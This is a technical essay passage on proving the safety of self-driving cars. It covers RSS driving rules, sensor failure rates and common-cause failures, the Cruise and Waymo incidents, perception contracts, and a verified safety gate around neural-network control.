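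A developer could put cars on the road before planning every region in detail. The first cars could drive below 20 km/h in most conditions, since at that speed they stop quickly and seldom kill pedestrians. The developer could then add faster regions one at a time, as engineers finish the proofs and tests.

The researchers used separate regions rather than put probability distributions for grip and braking into the RSS formula, because with distributions nothing in the result would be proved. The proof stays exact within each region, and the uncertainty is about whether the car has chosen the right one.

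The car chooses a region by combining what it measures with what it has reason to expect. On a near-freezing day, it might switch to a region for icy roads before a bridge, because bridges freeze before the road does. It might also test its brakes occasionally to check that they still work as well as it assumes. If a ball rolled into the street, the car would slow down sharply, since a child may follow. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of these switches to future work.

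That mathematics would supply one of the terms in Manheim's bound. Suppose a car mistakes ice for dry road on one kilometre in 100,000, and the vehicle ahead brakes hard once every 1,000 kilometres. If these events are independent, they coincide about once in 100 million kilometres, but they probably aren't, because people brake suddenly when they discover ice. If hard braking is ten times as common on icy roads, the two coincide once in 10 million kilometres.

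The hardest case is a surface that changes while the car is already braking. A proof for dry roads stops applying at the first patch of ice, and by then the car can't lengthen its gap. The car therefore has to choose a region that allows for ice patches before it has seen any, and keep the longer gap even on cold days when the road has no ice.

### Pedestrians and hidden spaces

RSS applies the same reasoning to pedestrians, with different numbers. On a residential street, pedestrians have priority, and one who is standing still may set off in any direction. If they take half a second to react and can speed up and slow down at 2 m/s², they cover at most 50 centimetres before stopping, so the car must be able to stop before it comes that close to them. For somebody running at 10 km/h, the RSS paper gives a distance of about 15 metres, although its formula yields only about 5 with the same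 values.

These distances are short because the rule assumes that the pedestrian also reacts to the danger and stops. Most adults do, but a toddler chasing a ball may not.

Where cars have priority, RSS lets them assume more about what other road users will do. A car approaching a green light may assume that somebody waiting at the crossing will stay on the pavement, so it does not have to slow down. The car must brake if the person steps out while it can still stop, but RSS does not hold it responsible for hitting someone who steps out later than that.

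RSS needs further assumptions about areas the car cannot see. A car waiting to pull out beside a building cannot see all the traffic on the main road, and if it had to allow for a vehicle approaching at any speed, it could never leave. RSS therefore assumes a maximum speed for unseen road users. This includes pedestrians, so a car passing a row of parked vehicles may assume that no child will run out from between them.

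When that assumption is wrong, the outcome depends on the car's speed. Suppose a child appears 10 metres ahead and the car brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second. From 30 km/h it stops in 8.5 metres. From 50 km/h it hits the child at about 43 km/h. But Koopman and colleagues point out that traffic would stop altogether if cars treated every parked vehicle as certain to hide a child. They would make the car slow down at signs of danger, such as children playing nearby, and let it drive faster in the middle of the night.

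On a motorway, RSS lets a car following a van assume that the van keeps a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. If the van instead swerves round a stationary vehicle at the last moment, the car may have neither the distance to stop nor a free lane to move into. RSS's designers accept that nobody is clearly responsible for the resulting crash, because the car made a permitted assumption and the van was not in the collision. Such a crash would not count against a bound on at-fault crashes, even if people died in it.

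### Causing a crash and being able to prevent it

These assumptions were central to the dispute over Manheim's original wording, that cars following the rules would only "have" accidents when their sensors were wrong. Oliver Habryka, a commenter, objected and gave three examples of what else could go wrong: the road could be more slippery than the car's software estimates, the software could misread the road layout despite accurate sensor data, or an obstruction could force the car to leave the marked road for a few metres.

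Habryka also wrote, incorrectly, that RSS does not mention pedestrians. Another commenter pointed out that Mobileye's explanation of the fourth rule describes children at a school drop-off, and Manheim referred Habryka to the formal definitions. Habryka then called the treatment of pedestrians extremely cursory and objected that RSS assumes pedestrians follow the rules too, which real pedestrians often don't.

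Manheim's change from "have" to "cause" corrected the worst error, but Habryka's first two examples also count against the corrected sentence. If a car slides into a van because its software overestimated the grip, the car has caused the crash, nobody else has broken a rule, and every sensor may have worked. Manheim answers that slippery roads belong to traditional engineering analysis, which would give them their own failure rate. That could work, but the bound would then have to include more than the sensor failure rate.

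Habryka and Manheim disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Habryka accepted that RSS contains valid proofs about a very simplified world, and Manheim agreed that the assumptions about other people drastically limit what those proofs cover. They still disagreed about whether a car that follows RSS is safe in a sense that matters. Habryka argued that it could drive very recklessly among pedestrians if its assumptions about them were wrong. Manheim replied that RSS makes cars yield on residential streets and keep out of the 50-centimetre circle, and that nobody expects a human driver to avoid every person who runs out from behind an obstacle.

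Manheim is right about the standard for human drivers and that the rules forbid much of what people would call reckless. Habryka's point is harder to answer when the values assumed in the rules are wrong, because a car that follows the rules exactly will then pass too close to people, and the proof will not reveal the problem.

A different commenter, who had raised the cases of the oil spill and the icy road, doubted that any formula could settle fault. One way to avoid tracing causes back forever is to ask whether the car could have prevented the crash by acting differently. If a saboteur removes a stop sign and an autonomous car drives into the junction and crashes, the car may be at fault under this test as well as the saboteur, since a careful driver might have seen the danger even without the sign. Manheim's post takes the opposite view, because people do not blame a human driver in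 that position. The commenter was also uneasy about motives, and quoted a document from the RSS website about protecting manufacturers from "unreasonable and unwarranted liability assignment". Manufacturers have an obvious interest in how a formal rule defines reasonable behaviour.

The fifth rule requires a car to prevent a crash when it safely can. Manheim remarked in the discussion that it is the hardest of the five rules and that the guarantee of not being at fault does not generally depend on it. On that view, a car could satisfy the guarantee and still drive into a collision it had plenty of room to avoid. The full definitions of RSS are stricter, because they count a safe evasive manoeuvre as part of the proper response, so a car that fails to attempt one is also responsible.

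### What IEEE 2846 asks developers to write down

If fault depends on what counts as reasonable, developers should at least state their assumptions. The engineering association IEEE issued a standard for this, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) describes it as a minimum set of bounded assumptions about how other road users can reasonably be expected to behave. Developers must consider these assumptions for each of a set of driving scenarios when they build a safety model such as RSS. For a car behind a van, one assumption would be how hard the van may brake. The standard also describes ways to check whether a model takes the assumptions into account.

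A developer can comply with the IEEE standard and still make wrong assumptions about how people drive. On its page *WG: VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, the IEEE working group excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard's scope and states that the standard does not guarantee the whole system's safety.

The working group has since produced two additions. IEEE 3321, from 2024, is a guide to deciding which assumptions apply as a situation develops, and to finding and checking values for them. The second, 2846a, amends the standard itself. IEEE (2023) planned for it to cover more scenarios and more kinds of road user, and expected to finish it in early 2024. But IEEE now lists the amendment as an approved draft dated 2025, and the working group's page lists it as pending publication.

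The designers of RSS wanted regulators to choose the values, but IEEE is not a regulator. Unless a government adopts specific numbers, two manufacturers can both follow the IEEE standard, make different assumptions about the same van, and each have a proof that its own car was not at fault.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Two incidents involving driverless taxis show harms that a safe distance does not capture. In the first, on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car also hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). This account comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated the crash for Cruise and its owner, General Motors (Cruise, 2024).

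The woman had entered the crosswalk against a red light. The police cited her and the Nissan's driver, who had fled, and found the driver "most at fault".

Investigators disagree about whether the Cruise car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired to analyse the causes, found that the car could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car slowed only slightly, a fraction of a second before the impact. Working from the same reports, Koopman argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that the car had several possible ways to avoid the first impact, but that its software could not recognise that another vehicle was about to hit a pedestrian in the next lane.

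Applying RSS would probably lead to the same conclusion about fault as Exponent's. Under RSS, a car must take evasive action only once its own situation is dangerous, and the woman was in another lane until the Nissan hit her. An attentive human driver might well have slowed down on seeing somebody standing in front of a moving car, but RSS does not require a car to anticipate danger in that way.

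After the first impact, the car stopped, misclassified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over, dragging the woman underneath it, as Fortune (2024) reported. According to Fox Business, Exponent found that the car did not detect where she was and misidentified both its own position and which part of it had hit her. Koopman adds that her legs were partly in view of one of the car's cameras. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which suspended Cruise's permit three weeks later, concluded that the manoeuvre had increased the risk of further injury and might have caused further injury.

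A safe distance is meant to prevent contact, so the theorem doesn't apply once the car has touched someone. RSS forbids a stopped car to set off while the gap in front of it is unsafe, which could be read as forbidding the manoeuvre, but the software had lost track of the woman and so had no gap to measure. Koopman suggests a much simpler precaution: after hitting a pedestrian, the car should stay where it is until a remote operator confirms that it can move. That rule would still have depended on the car detecting that it had hit a person, unlike a rule to wait after any collision.

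A count of at-fault crashes would probably omit the first impact, because the Nissan's driver caused it, and might also omit the dragging, because it was not a separate crash. Yet Quinn Emanuel's report calls the accident the most severe in Cruise's history.

### Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the federal road safety regulator, describes the second case, in which the company's driverless cars entered freeway construction zones 13 times without a collision. Six of the entries were in Phoenix in April 2026, when cars drove past signs closing a ramp. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when cars drove between the cones marking off a closed lane.

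A car in an empty closed lane can satisfy the distance rules while driving at speed towards people working on foot, because there is no vehicle ahead of it. Assuming that there are no pedestrians would be reasonable on an open freeway. In Koopman and colleagues' terms, these cars were in one region and drove as if they were in another.

Waymo says the Bay Area entries may have happened because the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Better sensors might help the software recognise the zone, but they would not fix the second problem, which is a mistake in how the software ranks its rules. A proof that the software follows its ranking would not have revealed that mistake.

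Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. In November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from all California freeways (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The DMV said the new incidents had happened despite Waymo's corrective actions. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

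Waymo has since filed another recall over cars entering closed lanes, this time before finishing a remedy. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car website's summary of the filing, reports 11 more entries between 1 October and 9 November. With the 13 from the spring, that makes 24 entries without a reported collision or injury. None of them would count toward a bound on at-fault crashes, although any of them could have killed a worker in the car's path.

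A second recall, which Waymo filed on the same day, followed a crash. A Waymo car had stopped at the hand signal of a police officer directing traffic. Passing traffic then hid the officer from view, and the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. The RSS rules for hidden spaces concern vehicles and people that the car cannot see, but here the car had to remember an instruction that still applied after the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished updating its cars for this case on 6 November, almost six months after the crash, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

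## Sensor reliability: from component failure rates to missed objects

The driving rules take the positions and speeds of other road users as given, but a car can get these wrong in three ways. A sensor can break, as when a radar's amplifier weakens. A working sensor may be unable to see, as when a camera faces a low sun, or the software may misread good data, as when a neural network labels a clearly visible van as sky. Manheim's bound needs a failure rate that covers all three, but engineers have a well-established method of estimating that rate only for broken hardware.

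### Broken hardware

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics, sets targets for random hardware failures. Engineers measure the failure rate in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation. For the most serious hazards, the target is a rate below 10 FIT, or 10⁻⁸ per hour.

Engineers estimate a sensor's failure rate by adding up the rates of its parts. Suppose the laser, detector, scanning motor and electronics of a lidar contribute 200, 100, 500 and 200 FIT. The lidar then fails at 1,000 FIT, or once in a million hours, which is a hundred times the limit of 10 FIT. If built-in diagnostics catch 99 per cent of these failures soon enough for the car to slow down and stop, the rate of undetected failures falls to 10 FIT, which meets the limit.

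This calculation treats the failure rate as constant and each part as either working or broken, but sensors also wear out gradually. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) catalogues such faults in cameras, lidar and radar. As a lidar ages, its laser loses power and its detection range shrinks. With the motorway values used earlier, a car travelling at 30 m/s needs 139 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle. If its lidar detects objects only within 100 metres, the car will detect the obstacle too late to stop, even though the lidar is still sending data and may pass a simple check.

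Possenti and colleagues also found that there is much less research on radar hardware faults than on camera faults, and that public datasets mostly cover bad weather. They therefore wrote software that adds 94 kinds of artificial fault to recorded sensor data, so that developers can test whether their diagnostics detect them. Their catalogue of faults includes errors in a sensor's built-in software, such as buffer overflows. A verified kernel in the car's main computer does not prevent these errors, because a camera or radar runs its own code on its own processor.

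### Working sensors that cannot see

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, so it does not cover a working camera blinded by the sun. That hazard falls under ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but whose design is not good enough for the situation. Other examples are fog and a neural network that runs correctly but mistakes a van for sky. An ordinary programming bug in the same software would fall under ISO 26262.

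How often a camera is blinded depends on where and when the car drives, so engineers have to estimate how often each difficult condition occurs and how often it leads to an error. If a car spends one hour in 1,000 facing a low sun, and the camera misses something important once in every ten of those hours, low sun causes one such miss in 10,000 hours of driving.

Adding up the rates for separate conditions can also underestimate the total, because faults interact. A lidar with a slightly weakened laser may work well on a clear day, and a new lidar may work in light fog, but the weakened one may fail in the fog. Possenti and colleagues classify such combinations separately as "synergistic" faults and report that nobody had catalogued them systematically.

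### Misses that matter for safety

A miss rate also depends on what counts as a miss. Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, counts a sensing failure only if it affects the car's ability to comply with a safety model such as RSS. An overlooked object 50 metres off the side of the road does not count, because RSS would not have required the car to do anything differently. A van that disappears from one camera image in 60 usually does not count either, because the car can detect it again and still brake in time. For Manheim's bound, engineers therefore need the rate of safety-relevant misses, not the rate of all perception errors.

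Sensors can also report "ghosts", objects that are not there. Weast treats these mainly as a discomfort, since a car that brakes for no reason will not cause a crash as long as the drivers behind keep a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, however, count a ghost as safety-critical if it makes the car treat a safe situation as dangerous, because braking hard at high speed may be dangerous when someone is following. Under RSS, the driver behind would normally be at fault for the resulting crash, so a bound on the automated car's at-fault crashes would exclude most of these collisions.

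In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues calculated how hard a car would have had to brake for each object that a detector missed in two public collections of recorded drives. In one of them, nuScenes, 70 to 84 per cent of the missed cars and trucks would have required only gentle braking of less than 2 m/s². This supports Weast's view that a raw count of misses greatly overstates the danger.

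The remaining misses are far too frequent to support a bound on the crash rate. BEVFusion, a detector that combines cameras and lidar, missed 3,865 cars at some point in about 50 minutes of nuScenes recordings, and 919 of these would have required braking of at least 4 m/s². Roughly 90 per cent of such misses involved cars outside the vehicle's path, which were counted because the calculation ignored lanes. That leaves about 90 in 50 minutes, or more than 100 an hour, while Weast wants no more than one in 10,000 hours.

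This comparison is unfair to commercial systems because BEVFusion is a research detector, and a car could count as missed if the detector lost it briefly or placed it more than 2 metres from its true position. Kaul and colleagues recommend their method for finding cases worth examining, not for certifying safety. But standard accuracy scores are not a reliable substitute. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports that BEVFusion scores well on the usual measures but less well on one that emphasises dangerous errors.

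### Two channels and their shared failures

Most designs combine cameras, radar and lidar into a single picture of the surroundings. Weast objects that software built to use all three may fail when mud covers the camera. He proposes two separate channels, one with only cameras and the other with radar and lidar, each able to drive the car safely on its own.

Weast's target for each channel is one safety-relevant failure in 10,000 hours, a probability of 10⁻⁴ in any hour. If the channels fail independently, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or once in 100 million hours. He calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver. But he puts the human rate at one injury accident in 50,000 hours, which makes the improvement 2,000-fold.

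The multiplication is valid only if the channels have no common-cause failures, in which one event disables both. Let p be the probability that a channel fails in an hour, and β the fraction of its failures that also disable the other channel. The probability that both fail is then about

βp + (1 − β)²p².

With p = 10⁻⁴, even a small β makes a large difference:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail, per hour | Average time between double failures |
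|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours |
| 0.01% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50 million hours |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 9 million hours |
| 1% | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| 10% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |

If 1 per cent of failures have a common cause, nearly all double failures come from that 1 per cent. Making each channel ten times more reliable reduces double failures about tenfold rather than a hundredfold, unless engineers also reduce the shared fraction. A third channel does not help against a cause that disables all three.

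Some common causes are unrelated to the view of the road. Both channels may share a power supply, or run on the same computer, where a kernel crash like the one the seL4 Foundation disclosed in July 2026 would stop both. Developers may also have trained both on labels with the same mistakes.

How long a failure lasts also matters. The 10⁻⁸ figure holds only if a failed channel works again by the next hour. If channels can fail unnoticed and mechanics check both only after every 100 hours of driving, each has about a 1 per cent chance of failing between checks. Both then fail in about one interval in 10,000, or 10⁻⁶ per hour, even with no common cause. Diagnostics therefore have to detect a failed channel while the other can still drive the car safely. Possenti and colleagues point out that methods for combining sensors often compensate for a degraded sensor without identifying which one is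 faulty.

### Testing each channel separately

Two channels would also make testing much easier. If a channel fails with probability p in each hour, the probability that it gets through n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need this to be at most 0.05, which gives

n ≥ −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p.

To show a rate of 10⁻⁴, testers need 30,000 hours without a failure, or 300 hours for each car in a fleet of 100. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 hours. To show a rate of 10⁻⁸ for the pair directly, they would need 300 million hours, and the same 100 cars would have to drive nonstop for more than 340 years.

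*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) derives this rule and adds a correction for testing two channels. Being 95 per cent confident about both at once requires somewhat more confidence in each. This raises the requirement to about 37,000 hours per channel, still thousands of times less than testing the pair together would take.

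Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had used the same idea in the original RSS paper, but with three subsystems and a majority vote. With this vote, the car makes an error only if at least two subsystems make the same kind of error. Braking whenever any subsystem reports danger would be simpler and would prevent more misses, but the car would also brake for every ghost.

The paper's proof allows limited dependence between subsystems. It assumes that any two miss a danger together with probability at most cp², where c would be 1 if they were independent. Three subsystems form three pairs, so the probability that a majority misses the danger is at most 3cp². The same limit applies to ghosts, so the total is at most 6cp². If each subsystem has an error rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and c is 1, this limit is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the paper's target of 10⁻⁹.

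On this basis, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest that about 100,000 hours of data would be enough to test the subsystems separately, compared with a billion hours for the whole system, which is roughly the time 3.3 million American drivers spend driving in a year. They would use recordings of human drivers, so that developers could test each new version of the software on the same data. This assumes that an autonomous car encounters nearly the same scenes as the human drivers did. The researchers think a car's driving style has only a minor effect on what its sensors record.

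However, their target leaves little room for dependence, since c can't exceed about 1.7. They defend the assumption of near-independence by pointing to how the sensors work. Radar works well in bad weather but can fail because of irrelevant metal objects, while the reverse is true of cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the camera tends to miss objects, while the lidar may detect objects that aren't there because its pulses reflect off particles in the air. These false detections would also make the car slow down.

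This is a good reason to expect less dependence between different types of sensor than between two cameras. But it describes typical failures, and the calculation must hold for failures that happen once in 100,000 hours.

Gottschalk and colleagues show how hard it is to check that two channels fail independently. In their version, the probability of a double failure is approximately ρp + p², where ρ is the correlation between the two channels' failures, not the response time. With a correlation of 0.01, a second channel can reduce failures by a factor of 100 at most, however reliable each channel is. To prove that the correlation is low enough for the full benefit, testers need about as much data as they would to test the pair directly. Testing the channels separately therefore saves hundreds of millions of hours only if engineers accept near-independence on other grounds.

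Double failures are also the hardest to find in recorded data. A van missed by one channel shows up as a disagreement between the two, but if both miss it, the recording looks like an empty road, and someone has to work out from other evidence what was there. In 2021 Gottschalk and colleagues estimated that labelling enough images by hand to test camera perception directly would cost at least €1.16 trillion. AI can now make labelling much cheaper, but an AI labeller may miss the same objects as the networks it is checking.

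### How often cameras and lidar miss the same object

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, measured how often a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector miss the same objects. They ran both on the same nuScenes recordings and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each one found. The fourth column below shows how often both would miss an object if their errors were independent.

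| Distance from the car | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

The miss rates are high because they include every labelled object at a single moment, even if it was partly hidden or irrelevant to the car. Adding the camera reduced the share of objects missed within 10 metres from 15.6 per cent with lidar alone to 5.2 per cent. The camera was especially useful for small objects. It was the only sensor to detect 16.8 per cent of traffic cones, compared with 2.9 per cent of trucks.

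But the detectors missed the same objects more often than they would have if their errors were independent, by a factor of 1.8 within 10 metres. This factor corresponds to c in the RSS proof and is already slightly above the limit of 1.7. Some objects are probably hard for both sensors to detect because they are small, distant or partly hidden, which would explain the shared misses.

These results do not measure how strongly rare failures depend on each other. Within 10 metres, the factor of 1.8 is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.16. If engineers improved each channel to one failure in 10,000 hours and the factor stayed at 1.8, the probability of both failing in the same hour would be 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. If the correlation stayed at 0.16 instead, the probability would be 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, about 900 times higher. The second figure may well be more accurate, because engineers will fix the easy errors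 first and leave the scenes that are difficult for every sensor.

Cao and colleagues did not study radar, and their data could not separate out the effects of weather and lighting. Other work suggests that different sensors share several causes of failure. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) describes a hazard analysis that found that transparent and reflective objects are a problem for both cameras and lidar. A glass panel on the back of a lorry could be one example. According to the sources that Possenti and colleagues review, temperature changes can disturb the calibration of both lidar and radar, and dirt can block a lidar's window and weaken a radar's signal. Spray from a muddy road could therefore degrade both, even though they work on different physical principles.

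Using different software on the same data does little to remove the dependence. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and compared their mistakes. When both networks learned from the same examples, the correlation between their mistakes was 0.71, and it barely changed if the networks had different designs. Training them on separate examples reduced it to 0.58. A special training method could reduce it to zero but made the individual networks less accurate.

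In another experiment, Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors by showing the networks three-dimensional digits from different directions. This lowered the correlation further, but not enough to get the full benefit of redundancy. Recognising digits is very different from driving, and they caution that their findings do not directly apply to combinations of camera, lidar and radar. The experiments do show that developers need evidence of independence even when they have tried to create it.

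### Perception contracts

Formal methods can reduce how much a car relies on perfect perception. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (January 2024) describes the "perception contracts" used by a group led by the computer scientist Sayan Mitra. A contract specifies how far the perception software's estimates may be from the truth, and the group proves that the vehicle stays safe as long as every estimate is within that range. Similarly, a driver whose speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 mph can avoid speeding by keeping the reading at least 5 mph below the limit.

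For the safe-distance rule, a contract might allow an error of 2 metres in the measured gap and 1 m/s in the estimated speed of the van ahead. In the motorway example, the car is travelling at 30 m/s and the van's estimated speed is also 30 m/s. The van's true speed may be only 29 m/s, which adds 3.7 metres to the safe distance, and the true gap may be 2 metres smaller than measured. The car therefore has to keep a measured gap of about 89 metres instead of 83. The proof covers every estimate within these error limits and does not depend on how the neural network works.

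Engineers still have to show statistically that the network stays within that range. Suppose they test 300,000 images, chosen at random from the conditions in which the car will drive, and find no error outside the range. They can then be 95 per cent confident, by the 3/p rule, that fewer than one image in 100,000 causes such an error. A car that makes ten estimates a second makes 36,000 an hour, so it could still make such an error about once every three hours.

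To limit violations to one in 10,000 hours in this way, engineers would need more than a billion test images. Consecutive images show almost the same scene, so they would not all count. Gottschalk and colleagues assume the car has to move between 1 and 10 metres before a new image provides much new evidence. But most single violations are harmless, so a contract covering several images in a row could be easier to satisfy.

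The statistical result also assumes that the test images come from the same distribution as the images the car will encounter. If engineers collected the test images in summer, the 95 per cent confidence does not apply to driving in snow.

Mitra's group has proved the safety of lane-tracking for cars and of landing systems for aircraft. In both tasks the software always has something to measure, such as the distance from the centre of the lane. A van that the software fails to detect has no estimated position, so a limit on position errors does not cover it. Boeing, which worked with the group, wanted guarantees both for aligning an aircraft with the runway and for checking that the runway is clear. The improvement Boeing reported from simulations in 2024 was in alignment.

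### Verifying obstacle detection

Bansal and colleagues address missed objects more directly. The University of Illinois' *Verifiable Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* explains that neural networks usually detect and classify an object in one process, so confusion about what the object is can cause the car to miss it. The car only has to know that something is there to avoid a collision. The project therefore adds a separate safety layer that detects obstacles without classifying them, using methods simple enough to verify. The neural networks still handle navigation and the rest of the driving.

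In a 2022 paper, Bansal and colleagues analysed a conventional lidar algorithm of this kind and derived limits on what it can detect. Geometry makes such limits possible. Suppose a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically. At 83 metres, neighbouring beams are 29 centimetres apart, so at least one beam must hit any upright object at least that tall. If the algorithm needs three beams to report an obstacle, it can guarantee detection only for objects at least 87 centimetres tall, so the guarantee would not cover a car tyre lying in the road.

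This guarantee applies to every object that is large enough, including things nobody has seen before, so it does not depend on a particular distribution of objects. But it does depend on physical assumptions, mainly that the laser works at full power and that the object reflects enough of its light. Dark surfaces and heavy fog can make these assumptions false, so engineers have to measure how often that happens.

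The layer also can't predict what a detected object will do. It could make the car stop for a pedestrian standing in its lane, but to apply the RSS rules for somebody on the pavement, the car must first recognise that person as a pedestrian. Bansal and colleagues' argument is strongest for collisions in which the car did not detect an obstacle at all, and they report that the faults behind real fatal collisions began with such failures.

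### Objects the software has never seen

Dietterich's doubts about Manheim's proposal were specifically about perception. He distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from chance in familiar conditions, such as how often a network misses a pedestrian at dusk after training on many similar scenes. Dietterich considers that problem solved. The other comes from things unlike anything in the training data.

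A car can take extra care around a new kind of object only if it detects that the object is new. A neural network converts each image into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a program can then flag an image whose numbers are far from those of familiar scenes. But if the network represents the white side of an overturned trailer almost exactly as it represents a bright sky, the information that would distinguish them is lost, and no later calculation can recover it. Dietterich believes that nobody can guarantee a representation in which new things always stand out. He recommends very large vision models, trained on so many images that they probably capture most of the variety in the world, but he does not claim that they solve the problem.

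He sees the same difficulty in predicting movement. Toddlers, deer and kangaroos all move differently, and companies keep selling new kinds of scooters and other personal transport whose riders behave in unfamiliar ways.

His argument rules out a proof that the car will recognise everything, but a measured failure rate can still include failures on unfamiliar objects, at least until the roads change. A new type of scooter could make the measured rate wrong a month after the test. Unfamiliar objects are also a likely common cause of failure, because two networks trained without examples of overturned trailers may both fail to recognise one. A lidar layer that detects objects without classifying them would help here.

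Manheim supports research on reasoning about possibilities that a model leaves out, but does not think the car needs this ability, since the car only has to avoid causing accidents. This reply is convincing when a person suddenly runs into the road, because the car is not responsible under RSS. It is less convincing when the software mistakes the trailer for sky and the car hits it. That crash can happen without any other road user breaking a rule, so it should count against the bound.

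Dietterich also recommended the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as something organisations have to maintain after they deploy a system. A manufacturer would look for near misses, find their causes and change the design. On this view, the sensor failure rate in Manheim's calculation would need regular updating, and it could rise without any fault in the car if the manufacturer cut the staff who do this work.

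### Attacks on sensors

Manheim rightly excludes deliberate attacks from the sensor failure rate. An attacker, unlike fog, can wait until a mistake would be most dangerous. Multiplying the two channels' small failure probabilities also stops making sense when someone is trying to make both fail at once.

Researchers have tested several ways to do this. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2025 paper on how perception errors affect driving, cites examples including a 2019 attack on lidar perception, a 2021 attack that fools lidar perception by disturbing the car's record of its own path, and a 2021 paper on physical objects that are invisible to both cameras and lidar. The last attack is the most worrying for a design with two channels, although such an object may still show up on radar.

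To estimate a crash rate from an attack's success rate in an experiment, engineers also need to know how many people will try the attack, and that number could jump after somebody publishes instructions. Cars of the same model run the same software, so if one car fails to detect an object, the rest of the fleet probably will too. A verified kernel does not protect against misleading light that enters the camera lens.

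Manheim's answer is mostly legal. Somebody who paints a vehicle so that autonomous cars cannot recognise it could be charged with attempted murder, and insurance would not cover the damage. He compares the attacked car to the human driver at the junction with the missing stop sign, so the crash would not count against the bound. The comparison works less well if the painted vehicle still looks normal to people, because a human driver would have seen it and braked.

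## Putting a neural-network driver behind a verified gate

Manheim's argument requires a proof that the driving software obeys the rules whenever the sensor data are correct. Neural networks do much of the driving in self-driving cars, and nobody has proved this about them. Often there is no specification to prove, because engineers train a network to find vans in camera images when nobody can write down which patterns of pixels show a van. The size of the networks is also an obstacle. A common kind of artificial neuron passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero, and a proof may have to consider both cases for every neuron. Even 300 such neurons give up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, and a driving network has far more neurons.

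*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* therefore suggests leaving the network unproved and checking its commands with a gate made of simple, proved code. The gate blocks or replaces any command that would break the driving rules. The car might still hesitate at every junction or take the wrong exit, but it should not cause a crash.

A commenter on the post predicted that such a gate would either restrict the car so much that it could not drive well, or allow actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim agreed that this was the hardest part of the proposal but did not think it was unsolvable. He replied that the gate essentially only has to limit the car's speed unless the car is changing lanes, and that lane changes depend on a simple distance formula. He added that right-of-way rules are also simple if the car correctly detects that they apply, but that condition is harder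 to meet than the rest of his reply suggests.

### A fallback controller and a switch

Engineers usually build such a gate as a simplex architecture, which has a main controller, a simpler fallback controller and a switch that selects between them. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) gives the Boeing 777 as a similar example. The 777 has a complex flight controller and a second one, based on the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

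The switch has to hand over control while the fallback can still prevent a crash. If a car is travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary van 5 metres ahead, no controller can stop it in time. Designers therefore work out a recovery region, the set of situations from which the fallback can always keep the car safe. The main controller drives while the car is inside this region, and the fallback takes over before the car leaves it.

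An RSS rule supplies both parts. Its condition describes the recovery region, and its proper response is the fallback. In the motorway example, the network may drive without restriction while the van is more than 83 metres ahead. If the gap shrinks to 83 metres, the fallback brakes at 4 m/s² or more.

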